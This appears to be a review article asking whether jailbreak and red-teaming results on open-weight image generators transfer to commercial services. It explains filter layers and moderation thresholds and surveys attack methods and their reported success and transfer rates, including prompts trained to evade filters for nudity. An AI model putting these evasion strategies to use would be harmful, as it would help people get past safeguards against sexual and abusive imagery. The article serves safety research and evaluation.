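# Do red-teaming findings on open image models carry over to commercial image generators?

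## Open models, commercial systems and the meaning of carry-over

A text-to-image generator is software that turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. Some developers publish the trained parameters, or weights, of their generators, so anyone can download, run and alter them. These generators are called open-weight models. Other developers offer image generation as a service and surround the generator with filters, account rules and monitoring, most of which outsiders cannot inspect. A commercial system is this entire service, including the generator.

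*RISE* (Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers have done most of their red teaming (the deliberate search for a system's failures) on open models. Open models are practical for this work because researchers can run them on their own machines, make thousands of attempts and inspect the internal values, with no account to lose. *Open Models, Open Risks* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2026) observes that studies of this kind typically cover a small number of standard models under laboratory conditions. The question of carry-over is whether failures found in that setting also occur in the commercial systems. The technical literature mostly calls carry-over "transfer".

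### From prompt to picture

A text-to-image model typically has three parts. A text encoder converts the prompt into vectors, long lists of numbers that are similar for phrases with similar meanings. The generator starts from random noise and removes it in steps, guided by those vectors, until an image remains. It usually works on a compressed version of the image, called the latent, because processing every pixel would take far more computation. A decoder then expands the finished latent into the image that the user gets.

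The generator learns from captioned images. *Responsible Diffusion* (Wei, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works in latent diffusion, one of the most widely used designs. Developers compress an image, add a known sample of random noise ε to get a noisy latent z_t, and train a network to estimate that noise from z_t, the step number t and the encoded caption τ(y). Training reduces the average of ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, τ(y))‖², the squared gap between the true noise and the network's estimate ε_θ. Repeatedly subtracting the estimated noise then turns pure noise into a new picture that fits the text. The generator receives only τ(y), not the words of the prompt, so a filter that checks the words works from a different representation of the request than the generator does.

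Newer products divide the work in the same way but use different components. In FLUX.2, a family of image models from the German company Black Forest Labs, a vision-language model with 24 billion parameters interprets the prompt and any reference pictures, a rectified flow transformer generates the image, and a separate component compresses and restores images, according to The Decoder's *Black Forest Labs launches Flux 2 with a new multi-reference feature*. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, one of the baselines in *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026), also uses a transformer to generate images. Published parameter counts can omit the encoder, as in Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026), which gives 5.6 billion parameters for the generator alone. This matters for testing because two systems with the same generator but different encoders could react differently to the same prompt.

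A developer can add protection at any point along this path. *NSFW-Classifier Guided Prompt Sanitization for Safe Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) sorts existing methods into four groups: removing unsafe pictures from the training data, fine-tuning the trained model, steering the generation while it runs, and checking the finished image. It proposes cleaning up the prompt first. *SafeGuider* (2025) acts a step later, between the encoder and the generator, where a small classifier scores the encoded prompt. An encoding scored as safe goes through unchanged. Otherwise, the system searches for an altered encoding that drops the harmful part and keeps as much of the rest as it can.

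Hosted services add checks before and after generation. According to *Moderation in Real Time* (McDowell, 2026), the video-generation company Runway usually scans the user's input, generates output if the input passes, scans that output, and then either blocks it or shows it. Operators can also ban users' accounts.

Carry-over depends most on whether a protection is built into the model's weights or added around them. The effects of filtered training data and safety fine-tuning are present in every downloaded copy, although whoever downloads it can try to undo them. Prompt filters, image filters and account bans stay on the operator's server, so a downloaded copy runs without them unless the person running it installs replacements.

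### The model and the system

The model is the generator with its encoder and decoder, and the system is everything between the user's typed prompt and the displayed image. *DREAM* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines red teaming for image generators as a test of the system, in which the tester looks for varied prompts that draw unsafe output from the core model together with its filters and other processing components. Much confusion about carry-over comes from testing only a model and then reporting the results as findings about a system.

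The AI or Not audit *92% of Leading AI Image Generation Models Generate Fake Government IDs* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's image generator and Recraft v4 declined requests for fake identity documents of minors in their consumer apps but fulfilled the same requests through their developer interfaces. AI or Not sells detection of AI-generated content, so it has an interest in alarming results. Outsiders cannot be certain that both routes ran the same version of each model. If they did, each model had the same abilities on both routes and only the surrounding system differed.

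Kharlapenko and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison on their own machines. They put an open-weight FLUX.2 model behind a safety classifier, which gives each image a score, and varied only the moderation threshold, the score above which the system blocks the image. They compared a permissive threshold of 0.85 with a strict one of 0.05. They trained attacking language models against the permissive setting, where the best produced forbidden images in 13.0% of cases and a second method reached 8.3%. Against the strict setting, both rates fell to 0%.

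*Metaphor-based Jailbreak Attacks on Text-to-Image Models* (2025) reports the reverse experiment, which changed the generator and kept the filters. Prompts developed against Stable Diffusion 1.4 with a text filter and an image filter were sent unchanged to two newer open generators, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, behind the same filters. Success dropped a little but stayed above 50% on both of the study's measures. Together, the two experiments suggest that a finding can mostly hold when the generator changes but fail when the filter setting changes. The comparison is loose, because the experiments used different attacks and different rules for counting success, and because the first moved a trained attacker from one setting to another while the second moved fixed prompts.

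### Why "open" and "commercial" are not opposites

On 15 October 2026, Black Forest Labs released FLUX 3 Image Klein both as downloadable weights and as a paid service through its API. The paid version offers prompt upsampling, which automatically expands a short prompt into a more detailed one. When a customer uses it, the generator works from text the customer did not write. A prompt that succeeds on a local copy could therefore fail on the API even without a filter.

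The previous generation, FLUX.2, was even more mixed. Black Forest Labs offered two versions, pro and flex, only through its own services and launch partners. It published the weights of a third, dev, which Black Forest Labs (2025) describes as derived from the FLUX.2 base model, and pointed customers to seven outside companies that served it through their own interfaces, including Replicate and Cloudflare. Black Forest Labs also sells licences that let businesses customise its models and run them on their own hardware. "Commercial" can therefore describe a closed model on the developer's server, an open model on another company's server, or a licensed copy on a customer's own hardware.

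The safeguards around an open model's weights depend on who runs them. The Decoder's *Flux 2 small brings AI image generation and editing* reports that the published files for the small FLUX.2 klein models include filters for both prompts and images. NVIDIA hosts one of these models as a trial service and lists terms for its own guardrail alongside the model's licence in *black forest labs / flux.2-klein-4b*. According to Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026), the developer's licences for its most capable open models require filters, but the company acknowledges that others can deploy open models without its oversight and without appropriate safeguards. The same weights can therefore run in two services with different filters and in an unfiltered program on a home computer, so a red-teaming result primarily describes the setup that was tested.

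Open-weight models are not necessarily open in every respect. The European Open Source AI Index's *FLUX* entry records that the weights of FLUX.2 dev are behind an access gate on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and reports finding no list of the data sources. A researcher with the weights can study the model's behaviour in great detail but may still be unable to check what data it was trained on.

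### Jailbreaks, access and success rates

A jailbreak is an input that gets a system to produce what its rules forbid. Wei and colleagues distinguish it from the older idea of an adversarial attack, in which someone alters an input to make a model give a wrong answer. A jailbreak aims at an unsafe output, which may be exactly what the attacker asked for. The definition presupposes rules, so if a researcher plainly asks an unfiltered open model for a violent picture and gets one, the result is evidence of what the model can do, but the researcher has bypassed nothing. Such results should not count as jailbreaks in later comparisons with attempts on a guarded service.

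Attacks also differ in the access they need. In Wei and colleagues' terms, a white-box attacker has the parameters and code, a grey-box attacker can extract intermediate results, and a black-box attacker gets only the finished images. Open weights permit all three kinds of attack. A commercial system normally permits only black-box attacks, so an attacker cannot directly use any method that reads the target's internal values. *Red-Teaming Text-to-Image Systems by Rule-Based Preference Modeling* adds that many black-box methods still assume the attacker knows what kind of defence is in place, which users of a commercial interface often do not.

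Testers usually measure attacks by the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce a forbidden image. The rate means little unless they define an attempt and a success and say who or what judges the results. Kharlapenko and colleagues, for instance, generate three images for each prompt and count the prompt as a success if at least one image reaches a set score. Counting each image separately would usually give a lower rate for the same run. Researchers have not settled on a common rule, so Jin, Weng and colleagues (2025) built *JailbreakDiffBench*, a benchmark that assesses moderation filters and attacks separately.

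### Four levels of carry-over

When somebody claims that a finding carries over, the claim can concern any of four things.

- The exact prompt: the same text, sent unchanged to the second system, again yields a forbidden image.
- The general strategy: the idea behind the prompt works on the second system once a tester writes new prompts for it.
- The underlying weakness: the second generator has the same flaw, for example a learned ability to produce a forbidden kind of picture, whether or not anyone can reach it through the filters.
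- The conclusion about risk: what researchers inferred about likely harm from the first system is also true of the second.

Only the exact prompt has a simple measure. The tester collects the inputs that succeeded on the source, sends them to the target and computes

carry-over rate = inputs that succeed on both source and target ÷ inputs that succeed on the source.

Suppose a team finds 200 prompts that succeed on an open model, and 6 of them (3%) also succeed on a commercial service. With so few successes, the 3% is a rough estimate. If the prompts were independent, the result would be compatible with a rate from about 1% to 6%. Prompts from one template are not independent, which usually makes the range wider. The team also needs to compare the 3% with the rate for similar prompts that failed on the open model. If that rate were also 3%, success on the open model would not help predict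 success on the service.

The carry-over rate between two systems depends on the direction of transfer. *TYPO* (2026) reports an attack on four commercial image services in which prompts developed on each service were then sent to the other three. Prompts developed on OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 succeeded on Google's Nano Banana Pro 81% of the time, compared with 66% in the other direction. Between GPT-Image-2 and ByteDance's Seedream 5.0 Lite, the two rates were 76% and 57%. A single similarity score for each pair would hide these differences. All of these rates are between guarded services, so they do not measure how often attacks carry over from an unguarded open model to a guarded one.

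The invented 3% doesn't show whether the strategy carries over, because nobody in the first experiment tried to adapt anything. The service may have blocked 194 prompts over details of wording that a tester could change in minutes. If the team keeps the idea, writes 100 new prompts for the service and succeeds with 20, the strategy has carried over quite well despite the 3%. It could equally be that the six successes were accidents and that no new prompt would work.

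When 194 of 200 prompts fail against a commercial service, an outside tester can't tell whether the underlying model has the weakness. The model may produce forbidden images for all 200 prompts, with an output filter catching 194 of them, or the developer may have trained the ability away, leaving the filter nothing to catch. If the filter is responsible, the flaw is still there and will reappear when the operator loosens the threshold or another host serves the model unfiltered. This is a realistic possibility, since Kharlapenko and colleagues found that GPT-Image models offered two moderation settings through the interface they used, the default "auto" and a much more permissive "low".

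Risk depends on facts that the experiment did not measure. A person who wants one forbidden image does not need a high success rate. If they tried 20 of the 200 prompts at random, they would have a 47% chance of including at least one of the six that work, unless the operator closed the account after the first few blocked requests. Severity also matters, since a 3% success rate may be tolerable for mild gore but not for sexual images of a real person. Someone seeking a forbidden image may also have no use for the commercial service if the open model runs on a home computer and already produces the image.

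People who disagree about carry-over are often answering different questions, and three views are common. The first is that findings do carry over, because open and commercial generators share weaknesses that moderation hides but does not remove. *GenBreak* (2025) also raises this concern about platforms with content moderation. The second is that most findings do not carry over, because an attack that succeeds against a weakly protected open model rarely gets past the combined defences of a commercial system. Kharlapenko and colleagues' measurements support this view. The third is that open-weight models should be judged separately, whatever happens on commercial services, because anyone can run them without safeguards and, as Black Forest Labs acknowledges, nobody can withdraw every copy once a flaw is found.

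## The case that findings carry over

People who expect findings to carry over point out that open and commercial image generators use the same kinds of parts, learn from similar pictures and often check requests at the same points. If a weakness comes from one of these shared features, commercial systems should have it too. Zheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *JANUS*, report successful attacks on both open and commercial models and attribute them to "structural weaknesses" in current safety pipelines. *Red-Teaming Text-to-Image Models via In-Context Experience Replay and Semantic-Preserving Prompt Rewriting* (2024) adds that attackers accumulate knowledge. On this view, attackers can use what they learn in one red-teaming campaign against the next target, and a defence tested only against attackers without such knowledge will look stronger than it is.

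### How two systems could share a weakness

The simplest way for two image models to share a weakness is to use the same text encoder. If an encoder gives a harmless-looking prompt and an openly forbidden one nearly the same vectors, the generator will draw nearly the same picture for both. Any other system with that encoder has the same near-match, even if its generator is new. Image models do reuse encoders. The first Stable Diffusion models used CLIP, which OpenAI trained on captioned images and published. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 both use a version of CLIP alongside T5, a language model from Google.

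An exact prompt is more likely to carry over if the open and commercial models use the same text encoder than if their encoders are merely similar. Two encoders trained on ordinary language will mostly encode an ordinary sentence similarly, but there is no reason to expect this for a nonsense string that one of them happens to place near a forbidden phrase. *AutoPrompt* (2025) criticises earlier methods for producing such nonsense, which filters also block easily. Fluent prompts should carry over better, or at least the idea behind them should. The weakness of this argument is that commercial developers rarely disclose their encoders. Newer designs such as FLUX.2 use a large vision-language model instead of CLIP, so an attack that depends on a quirk of CLIP may not work on them.

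Two generators trained on overlapping data could share a flaw even if their encoders differ. Large collections of web images contain nudity and gore, and a generator trained on them learns to draw both. It also learns associations between words and images, so if captions naming a certain style of painting often accompany nudes, a prompt that names the style can produce a nude the user didn't request.

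In *Automated Red Teaming for Text-to-Image Models through Feedback-Guided Prompt Iteration*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) give an idea of how common this is. They searched Lexica, a website that collects prompts and the resulting images, for keywords related to seven kinds of harm. They took 560 prompts and ran them unchanged on Stable Diffusion 2.1. In 157 cases (28%), three text detectors classified the prompt as safe but an image detector flagged the image as harmful. A generator trained on similar captions would probably have some of the same associations.

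Overlap between the training images of open and commercial generators is evidence that they share underlying weaknesses. It is weaker evidence that the same prompt will expose a weakness in both, because developers select and caption their training images differently. The overlap is an inference, since outsiders usually cannot see what a commercial generator was trained on.

Safety classifiers can also share blind spots, particularly when developers build them from the same public components. Stable Diffusion's image filter computes a CLIP vector for the finished image and blocks the image if that vector is too similar to the vector of a listed unsafe topic, according to *FLIRT* (Mehrabi, Goyal and colleagues, 2023). A service whose filter also relies on CLIP may miss some of the same images. Sometimes an open model and a commercial one even have the same classifier around them. Kharlapenko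 and colleagues, for example, ran the FLUX.2 model on their own machines with OpenAI's moderation tools around it.

When two filters share blind spots, a forbidden image that gets past one can be much more likely to get past the other. Suppose filters A and B each miss 10% of forbidden images. If their errors are independent, a forbidden image that gets past A has a 10% chance of getting past B. If they miss exactly the same images, it is certain to get past B. Real filters presumably fall somewhere in between. Shared blind spots would make exact prompts more likely to carry over, at least until one operator retrains its classifier or changes its threshold. They have no bearing on whether the two generators share a flaw.

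Finally, systems with no common component can still share a weakness. A prompt leaves most of the picture unspecified, and the generator fills in the rest from what it has learned. A prompt filter checks only the words, so it can miss what the generator adds. Xu and colleagues look for this gap, counting a prompt as successful only if the text detectors pass it and an image detector flags the picture.

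Mehrabi and colleagues had measured something similar two years earlier. They had a language model search for prompts that made Stable Diffusion 1.4 produce unsafe images. A text classifier rated 82.7% of the prompts toxic, and 93.2% of all the prompts produced an image that the study's judges flagged. When the researchers also rewarded inoffensive wording, the share of toxic prompts fell to 6.7% and the share that produced a flagged image fell to 53.6%. On a lightly protected variant of the model, however, the share that produced a flagged image rose from 84.7% to 98.2%.

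Every system that checks prompts has some gap between the words it checks and the picture they produce. This supports the view that the general attack strategy carries over, though each target needs new wording. A service can narrow the gap by also checking the finished image. The attack must then produce a picture that the image filter misses as well, and exploiting the gap does not help with that.

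None of these mechanisms is enough to support the fourth level of carry-over, the conclusion about risk, because a shared flaw could be easy to exploit on one service and almost impossible to exploit on another.

### Tests that reused inputs

Only tests that reuse inputs measure carry-over directly. Many published attacks instead query the target repeatedly, revising the prompt after each response. *Jailbreaking Safeguarded Text-to-Image Models via Large Language Models* (2026) calls these "query-based" attacks and contrasts them with "no-box" attacks, in which the attacker prepares prompts without querying the target. A successful query-based attack shows that a commercial system has a weakness, but the attacker might have found it without any open model. The paper also reports that other, query-based attacks became more effective when combined with its no-box method, as one would expect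 if strategies carry over better than exact prompts.

The early evidence on reusing attack prompts comes entirely from open models. In 2023, Mehrabi and colleagues at Amazon attacked Stable Diffusion 1.4 and four variants protected by increasingly strong Safe Latent Diffusion, a method that steers the generator away from unsafe content while it runs. The attacks covered seven kinds of harm, including sexual content, violence, self-harm and hate. The researchers counted an attack as successful if either of two automatic classifiers, Q16 or NudeNet, flagged the image. When they tried successful prompts from one variant on another, between 50% and 99% worked again.

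These conditions were close to ideal because all five variants had the same encoder and the same trained generator, but protection still made a difference. Of the prompts found on the variant with the second-strongest protection, 99.4% worked on the unprotected model. Of those found on the unprotected model, 72.1% worked on that variant and 54.7% worked on the most protected one. A tester who takes prompts from an open model to a commercial service is usually also going from weaker to stronger protection.

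Xu and colleagues tested whether attacks found on one model worked on others, using a more varied set of models: Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1 and XL, and FLUX.1 dev, which has a different generator design. They covered seven harm categories and counted an image as a violation if any of five automatic detectors flagged it. Between 70% and 88% of attacks succeeded again on a different model. Prompts found on Stable Diffusion 1.5 succeeded on FLUX.1 dev 87% of the time, so the carry-over did not require a shared architecture.

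The unmodified Lexica prompts provide a rough baseline for these rates. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, they produced a flagged image in 30% of cases, whether or not the text detectors passed the prompt, while prompts reused from the other three models reached 70% to 73%. The prompt sets differ, and the counting may too, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the search found something the models have in common. However, Xu and colleagues ran the open models without external safety filters, so any weakness they share is in the generators rather than in such filters.

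Evidence that inputs carry over to commercial systems is thinner. *Red-Teaming Text-to-Image Models via In-Context Experience Replay and Semantic-Preserving Prompt Rewriting* reports that over 30% of its prompts, unadapted, got past the defences of DALL·E 3 and Midjourney. *AutoPrompt* also claims that its prompts carry over to commercial services, including the image platform Leonardo.ai, without further training on those services.

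*GenBreak* provides the clearest test. Its team fine-tuned a language model on example prompts, then trained it further by trial and error against an open image model that stood in for the real targets. This training rewarded prompts for evading filters, producing harmful images, and being fluent and varied. The team then tried prompts found on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and Stable Diffusion 3 once each on three commercial services. Automatic judges put the success rates for nudity at 70% on Leonardo.ai, 47% on Stability AI's service and 30% on fal.ai. The preprint came out in June 2025, and the peer-reviewed version appeared at the computer vision conference CVPR in June 2026.

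Here the exact prompts carried over from open models to services with their own moderation, and the rates are high. They probably understate what a persistent user could achieve, because the team tried each prompt only once and image generators produce a different picture each time. The Leonardo.ai result also has some independent support. Kharlapenko and colleagues attacked that service directly with their own method and reached 40.1% for nudity after people had checked the images, by far the highest rate among the four commercial systems in their main nudity comparison.

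The choice of targets limits how far the result extends. Stability AI developed Stable Diffusion, so in that test the team moved prompts from the company's open models to its own paid service. fal.ai largely hosts other developers' models. A sceptic could accept all three rates and still doubt that the prompts would work on services from OpenAI or Google, whose generators and filters may have much less in common with Stable Diffusion.

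### Attacks developed on the target itself

The highest success rates in this literature come from direct search. In *Transstratal Adversarial Attack*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 14 image models, including versions of Stable Diffusion, DALL·E and Midjourney, and 17 safety modules. They tried to produce "not safe for work" images, a loose label that usually means sexual or gory ones. In their method, language models write candidate prompts, and the search repeatedly selects and recombines those that are best at passing the defences and producing harmful images. The average success rate was 85.6%.

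Xie and colleagues' explanation resembles the argument about shared blind spots. They say that prompt filters, image filters and methods for erasing concepts from a model have overlapping vulnerabilities, so a single prompt can get past all of them. If that is right, adding another layer of the same kind will help less than one would expect from its accuracy alone. They also concede that earlier attacks on single layers were largely ineffective against the multi-layered defences of real systems. People on the other side of the debate could use this to argue that a weakness found in one filter alone would often fail to carry over to a complete service.

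The 85.6% is also an average over very different targets. If 11 of the 14 models were open and the attack succeeded on them 95% of the time, the average for the three commercial models would be about 51%. That would still be a serious failure rate, but it would suggest that commercial defences work better than the overall figure implies.

Two other papers from 2025 reported high attack success rates on DALL·E 3, OpenAI's image generator from 2023. Xu and colleagues made 20 attempts in each of their seven harm categories, 140 in all. Their attacking model could revise its prompts for up to three rounds based on DALL·E 3's output. Using the same five detectors, they counted 120 attempts (85.71%) as successful. DALL·E 3 rejected only nine requests after the revisions.

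The result before any revision is more useful for judging carry-over. The attacking model had learned from existing collections of prompts but had received no feedback from DALL·E 3, and 79 of its 140 attempts (56.43%) succeeded. Because the prompts were new, this is closer to carry-over of a strategy than of an exact prompt. In a similar test on Stable Diffusion 2.1, the initial rate was 38.21%, and it rose to 80.18% after three rounds. By the initial rate, the commercial service with its filters was no safer than an open model without them. That could be read as evidence that moderation only hides weaknesses, but a reader who doubts the judges would want to check the images first.

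*Red-Teaming Text-to-Image Systems by Rule-Based Preference Modeling* reports its best results on commercial interfaces. The method has a language model rewrite prompts, ranks the outcomes by a set of rules and fine-tunes the language model on the rankings. It uses NudeNet as an automatic judge of nudity. Kharlapenko and colleagues cite the paper's success rate on DALL·E 3 as 31.33% and say the method trains a separate attacker for each target. Because the method searches for attacks on each target directly, its results have little bearing on whether a finding from an open model would carry over.

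The two DALL·E 3 rates are hard to compare because the papers used different harm categories, judges and ways of counting attempts. Kharlapenko and colleagues later repeated the methods with stricter scoring and disputed both rates.

### What the reported numbers would establish

If *GenBreak*'s rates are right, nudity prompts that carry over unchanged are a practical concern for at least three services as they stood in mid-2025. Even at the lowest rate, 30%, someone who tried five of the prompts would have an 83% chance of at least one success, assuming that the prompts succeed or fail independently and that the operator does not step in. They would need a copy of the prompts but no skill in attacking image generators.

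More sources support the carry-over of strategies. Xu and colleagues' initial rate on DALL·E 3 is consistent with it. Kharlapenko and colleagues, who are otherwise sceptical of high reported rates, report that strategies discovered on one target can serve as the starting point for a search on another. Open models would then be useful for finding ideas cheaply, even if a tester has to rewrite every prompt for the commercial service.

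Direct search provides its strongest evidence about the underlying weakness. When a commercial service returns a forbidden image, it shows that the generator can draw one and that the developer has not trained the ability away. One confirmed image is enough to show this, whether the true success rate is 85% or 5%. But it does not show that the weakness has the same cause in open and commercial generators. They might have learned to draw the same thing from different data, in which case studying an open model's internals in detail would reveal little about the commercial one.

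*GenBreak*'s numbers would not establish that a typical finding carries over, because *GenBreak* trained its attacker to write prompts that evade filters and then tested those prompts on services with filters. Much red teaming of open models only records what an unfiltered generator will draw. Even if 70% of prompts designed to evade moderation succeed on a commercial service, the rate for prompts that were not designed to do so could be close to zero.

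## The case that most findings do not carry over

An attacker using an unfiltered open model only has to get the generator to produce a forbidden image. On a commercial service, the attacker also has to get past the filters, and the developer may have trained the generator not to produce such images. Suppose the text filter passes 20% of the attacker's prompts, the generator produces the forbidden image half the time, and the image filter misses 10% of those images. If these errors are independent, the attacker succeeds 50% of the time on the open model and 1% of the time on the service. If the safeguards tend to fail on the same prompts, the service's rate would be higher than 1%, perhaps much higher, so the argument needs measurements to support it.

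Most of the measurements come from Kharlapenko and colleagues, whose September 2026 preprint repeats several earlier attacks and presents a new one. The researchers work at White Circle, a company with a commercial interest in the results. According to SiliconANGLE's *White Circle raises $11M to help companies secure and monitor AI model* (2026), it sells a single interface that businesses can use to check the inputs and outputs of their AI models. In *AI Safety for Creative Tools*, White Circle offers to stress-test generative products and turn the results into live filters. The company benefits if customers believe that older tests are unreliable and that filters work, and the preprint supports both ideas. The preprint's new attack also looks better when the older ones do badly. SiliconANGLE lists OpenAI's head of developer experience among the investors, and OpenAI made two of the four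 services in the preprint's main comparison. Independent replication would therefore be valuable.

### One generator behind two thresholds

The preprint's most informative experiment compares two moderation thresholds around the same open FLUX.2 model. Kharlapenko and colleagues generated pictures with the 9-billion-parameter version of FLUX.2 klein and used OpenAI's classifier to score them for sexual content. At a threshold of 0.85, the system blocked only pictures that the classifier rated as very likely to be sexual, while at 0.05 it also blocked pictures with a low rated likelihood.

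Black Forest Labs (2026) had an outside firm, Cinder, red-team every open FLUX.2 model before release, so the generator had already been through some safety work. Any protection in the weights was therefore present at both thresholds.

The team then used two existing methods to train language models to write attack prompts. One was its own version of the feedback-guided method of Xu and colleagues, who had not released their code. The other was curiosity-driven red teaming, which researchers first developed to test language models.

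The feedback-guided method needs examples of successful prompts to learn from. Starting from 312 scenarios, the team made 1,444 image requests at the 0.85 threshold and got 51 images that its automatic judge counted as forbidden (3.5%). At the 0.05 threshold, the team made 1,550 requests and got three such images (0.2%).

Finally, the team tested the trained attackers at both thresholds. In this test, the feedback-guided attackers started without human-written attack prompts. The percentages below are the shares of images that the automatic judge counted as forbidden. The judge is a Google model that the team had checked against human labels. The "reward" is the signal an attacker gets during training that indicates which of its prompts worked.

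| Attacker | Trained and tested at 0.85 | Trained at 0.85, tested at 0.05 | Trained and tested at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 2.5% | not run | not run |
| Feedback-guided, original type of reward | 2.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Feedback-guided, stricter reward | 8.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Curiosity-driven, stricter reward | 13.0% | 0% | 0% |

Training with the original type of reward barely helped, even at the permissive threshold. Training with the stricter reward produced real gains at the permissive threshold but none at the strict threshold.

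The zeros are imprecise because they come from a small sample. The feedback-guided test used 75 prompts with five rewrites each, or about 375 images per setting. If the images were independent, a true rate of up to about 0.8% could still produce zero successes. Rewrites of the same prompt resemble each other, so the true rate could be somewhat higher. Even so, a fall from 8.3% to below 1% or 2% is large.

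Tightening the threshold from 0.85 to 0.05 could only remove successes, since any image that passes at 0.05 also passes at 0.85. The experiment shows how many it removed. During training, an image that the classifier scored at 0.80 received the same reward as one scored at 0.01, as long as the judge considered both forbidden. The attacker therefore had no incentive to learn to produce low-scoring images, and it apparently did not learn to.

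Training against the strict setting from the start, as a tester could do with a commercial service, did not work for these methods. Only three of 1,550 requests succeeded (last column), which gave the attacker almost nothing to learn from. Kharlapenko and colleagues say that the few successes at this setting came mostly from the human-written prompts used to collect the examples.

The two setups shared every component, including the generator, its encoder and the classifier, so none of these can explain the collapse. This makes it hard to infer carry-over from shared components, because the trained attackers' successes on one setup did not predict success on the other.

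The strict 0.05 threshold stopped two kinds of attacker, but the underlying weakness remained. The team's own attack still produced forbidden images for 4.75% of prompts, averaged over three runs. That figure is a share of prompts, not images, so it is not directly comparable with the table.

### From a local threshold to a hidden safety stack

A commercial safety stack, the full set of protective layers in a deployed system, contains much more than one adjustable threshold. OpenAI (2026) says that the core safety stack of ChatGPT Images 2.0 builds on the previous version's and adds safeguards for new risks. The product also has a "thinking mode", which can search the web and develop a basic prompt before producing the final image. Outsiders can't reproduce these parts on a local machine, and any of them could stop an attack that would pass a strict image filter, or conceivably let through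 one that the filter would block.

Outsiders also don't know whether commercial thresholds are near 0.05. A threshold that low probably blocks many permitted pictures, such as beach scenes or paintings of nudes, and a company with paying customers has a reason to avoid that. Kharlapenko and colleagues justify the strict setting by saying that it "qualitatively matches" well-protected commercial systems, because earlier trained attackers stop working on both. This is a similarity of results, so using it as evidence that attacks which fail at 0.05 will also fail on commercial services would be circular. The experiment shows that a change in moderation can be enough to stop a finding from carrying over, but other tests are needed to show how often this happens in practice.

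In one side experiment, the team trained an attack-writing model on results collected from the local setup at the 0.05 threshold, then tested it on DALL·E 3, a commercial service. Training raised the model's success rate on the local setup from 3.91% to 6.82%. On DALL·E 3, the automatic judge a recorded success rate of 6.19% for the untrained version and 5.35% for the trained one. The drop is small enough to be chance, but there is no sign that the training helped. The untrained version did about as well on DALL·E 3 as on the open model, so the attack itself worked on both, but what the model learned by practising on the open model seems to have helped only there.

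### Repeating older attacks on DALL·E 3

If findings commonly carried over, attacks that work well on open models should work at least sometimes on DALL·E 3. Kharlapenko and colleagues tested three published black-box attacks: SneakyPrompt, Perception-Guided Jailbreak and MACPrompt. The original papers reported success rates of 100%, 100% and 96% on open models. The team got 100%, 96% and 92% on the same models, but 0% for all three attacks on DALL·E 3 after people checked the images. Scoring with each method's own automatic judge also gave 0%, so stricter scoring cannot explain the difference.

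The close match on open models suggests that the team rebuilt the attacks competently, but it could not rebuild them exactly. Perception-Guided Jailbreak and MACPrompt both relied on language models that now refuse the task, so the team substituted an uncensored model of its own. A substitute that is good enough for an open model might still be worse than the original language models at producing the wording needed for DALL·E 3. The team calls its reproductions "best effort" and says it cannot guarantee the original performance.

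SneakyPrompt used about 200 prompts, and zero successes in 200 would be compatible with a true success rate of up to 1.5%, which is still far below 100%.

The preprint also re-tests the attack from *Red-Teaming Text-to-Image Systems by Rule-Based Preference Modeling*. With the public code, Kharlapenko and colleagues reached a 75% success rate on a protected open model, close to the original 77%. On DALL·E 3, only three of 990 images (0.3%) counted as successes under their stricter judge, rising to 1.7% after they retrained the attacker with that judge. The original test reported 31.33%, but it used ten hand-picked prompts that are not public, so the team had to choose 33 others. When they replaced these with simpler prompts, the attacker never succeeded. Much of the method's success on DALL·E 3 may therefore have come from the people who wrote its starting prompts.

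The evidence against Xu and colleagues' 85.71% on DALL·E 3 is less direct. Kharlapenko and colleagues' results for their version of that method come from the local FLUX.2 setup. They give reason to doubt the judging behind the 85.71% but don't show what the original attacker would have achieved on DALL·E 3 under stricter rules.

They also do not settle Zheng and colleagues' claim that their attack, JANUS, works on commercial models. The team's version succeeded on an open Stable Diffusion model and at the local 0.85 threshold, but failed at 0.05 and on DALL·E 3. The team had to use three substitute sets of 40 starting prompts each because the original set was not available. If starting prompts matter as much as they did for the preference-modeling attack, this failure is weak evidence against JANUS itself.

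Kharlapenko and colleagues ran the test that comes closest to measuring whether exact prompts carry over. They used prompts from DREAM, a study by Li and colleagues, who had published the prompts and suggested that others use them to evaluate image services. Kharlapenko and colleagues sent commercial services, unchanged, 1,024 prompts that DREAM had developed against Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a text filter and another 1,024 developed against the same model with an image filter. The automatic judge counted 0.8% as successful on DALL·E 3, though a human check would probably have removed some of those. None succeeded on GPT-Image-2.

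These prompts had already been selected for getting past a filter, so the result is stronger evidence than a failure of prompts written for an unprotected model would be. But Stable Diffusion 1.5 is an old model, and DREAM's filters were much simpler than those in modern commercial generators. Prompts developed against a newer open model with stronger filters might do better.

Other researchers report far higher rates on the same service. Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming NSFW Image Classifiers as Text-to-Image Safeguards*, say that prompts that produced "not safe for work" images from DALL·E 3 0% of the time in their original wording did so over 50% of the time after being rewritten with the team's method. This is a serious counterexample to the idea that DALL·E 3 resists almost everything. Whether it contradicts the re-tests depends on what counted as a success, since "not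 safe for work" can cover much more than the explicit nudity that Kharlapenko and colleagues required.

Researchers can no longer settle the disagreement by running all the attacks on DALL·E 3 through OpenAI's API. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company removed the model from the API on 12 May 2026 and now recommends GPT-Image-2.6 models as replacements for some older image models. The existing re-tests show only how DALL·E 3 behaved at the time of testing. Developers often block prompts that used to work, so an attack could have succeeded at publication and failed two years later.

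### Inputs that fit one model too closely

Research on models that take a picture and a question and answer in text offers a parallel. An attacker with full access to such a model can adjust a picture's pixels, step by step, until the model answers questions it should refuse. Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, did this with Chameleon-7B, an open model from Meta. Their best pictures got harmful answers to 72.5% of 80 test questions not used to create the pictures.

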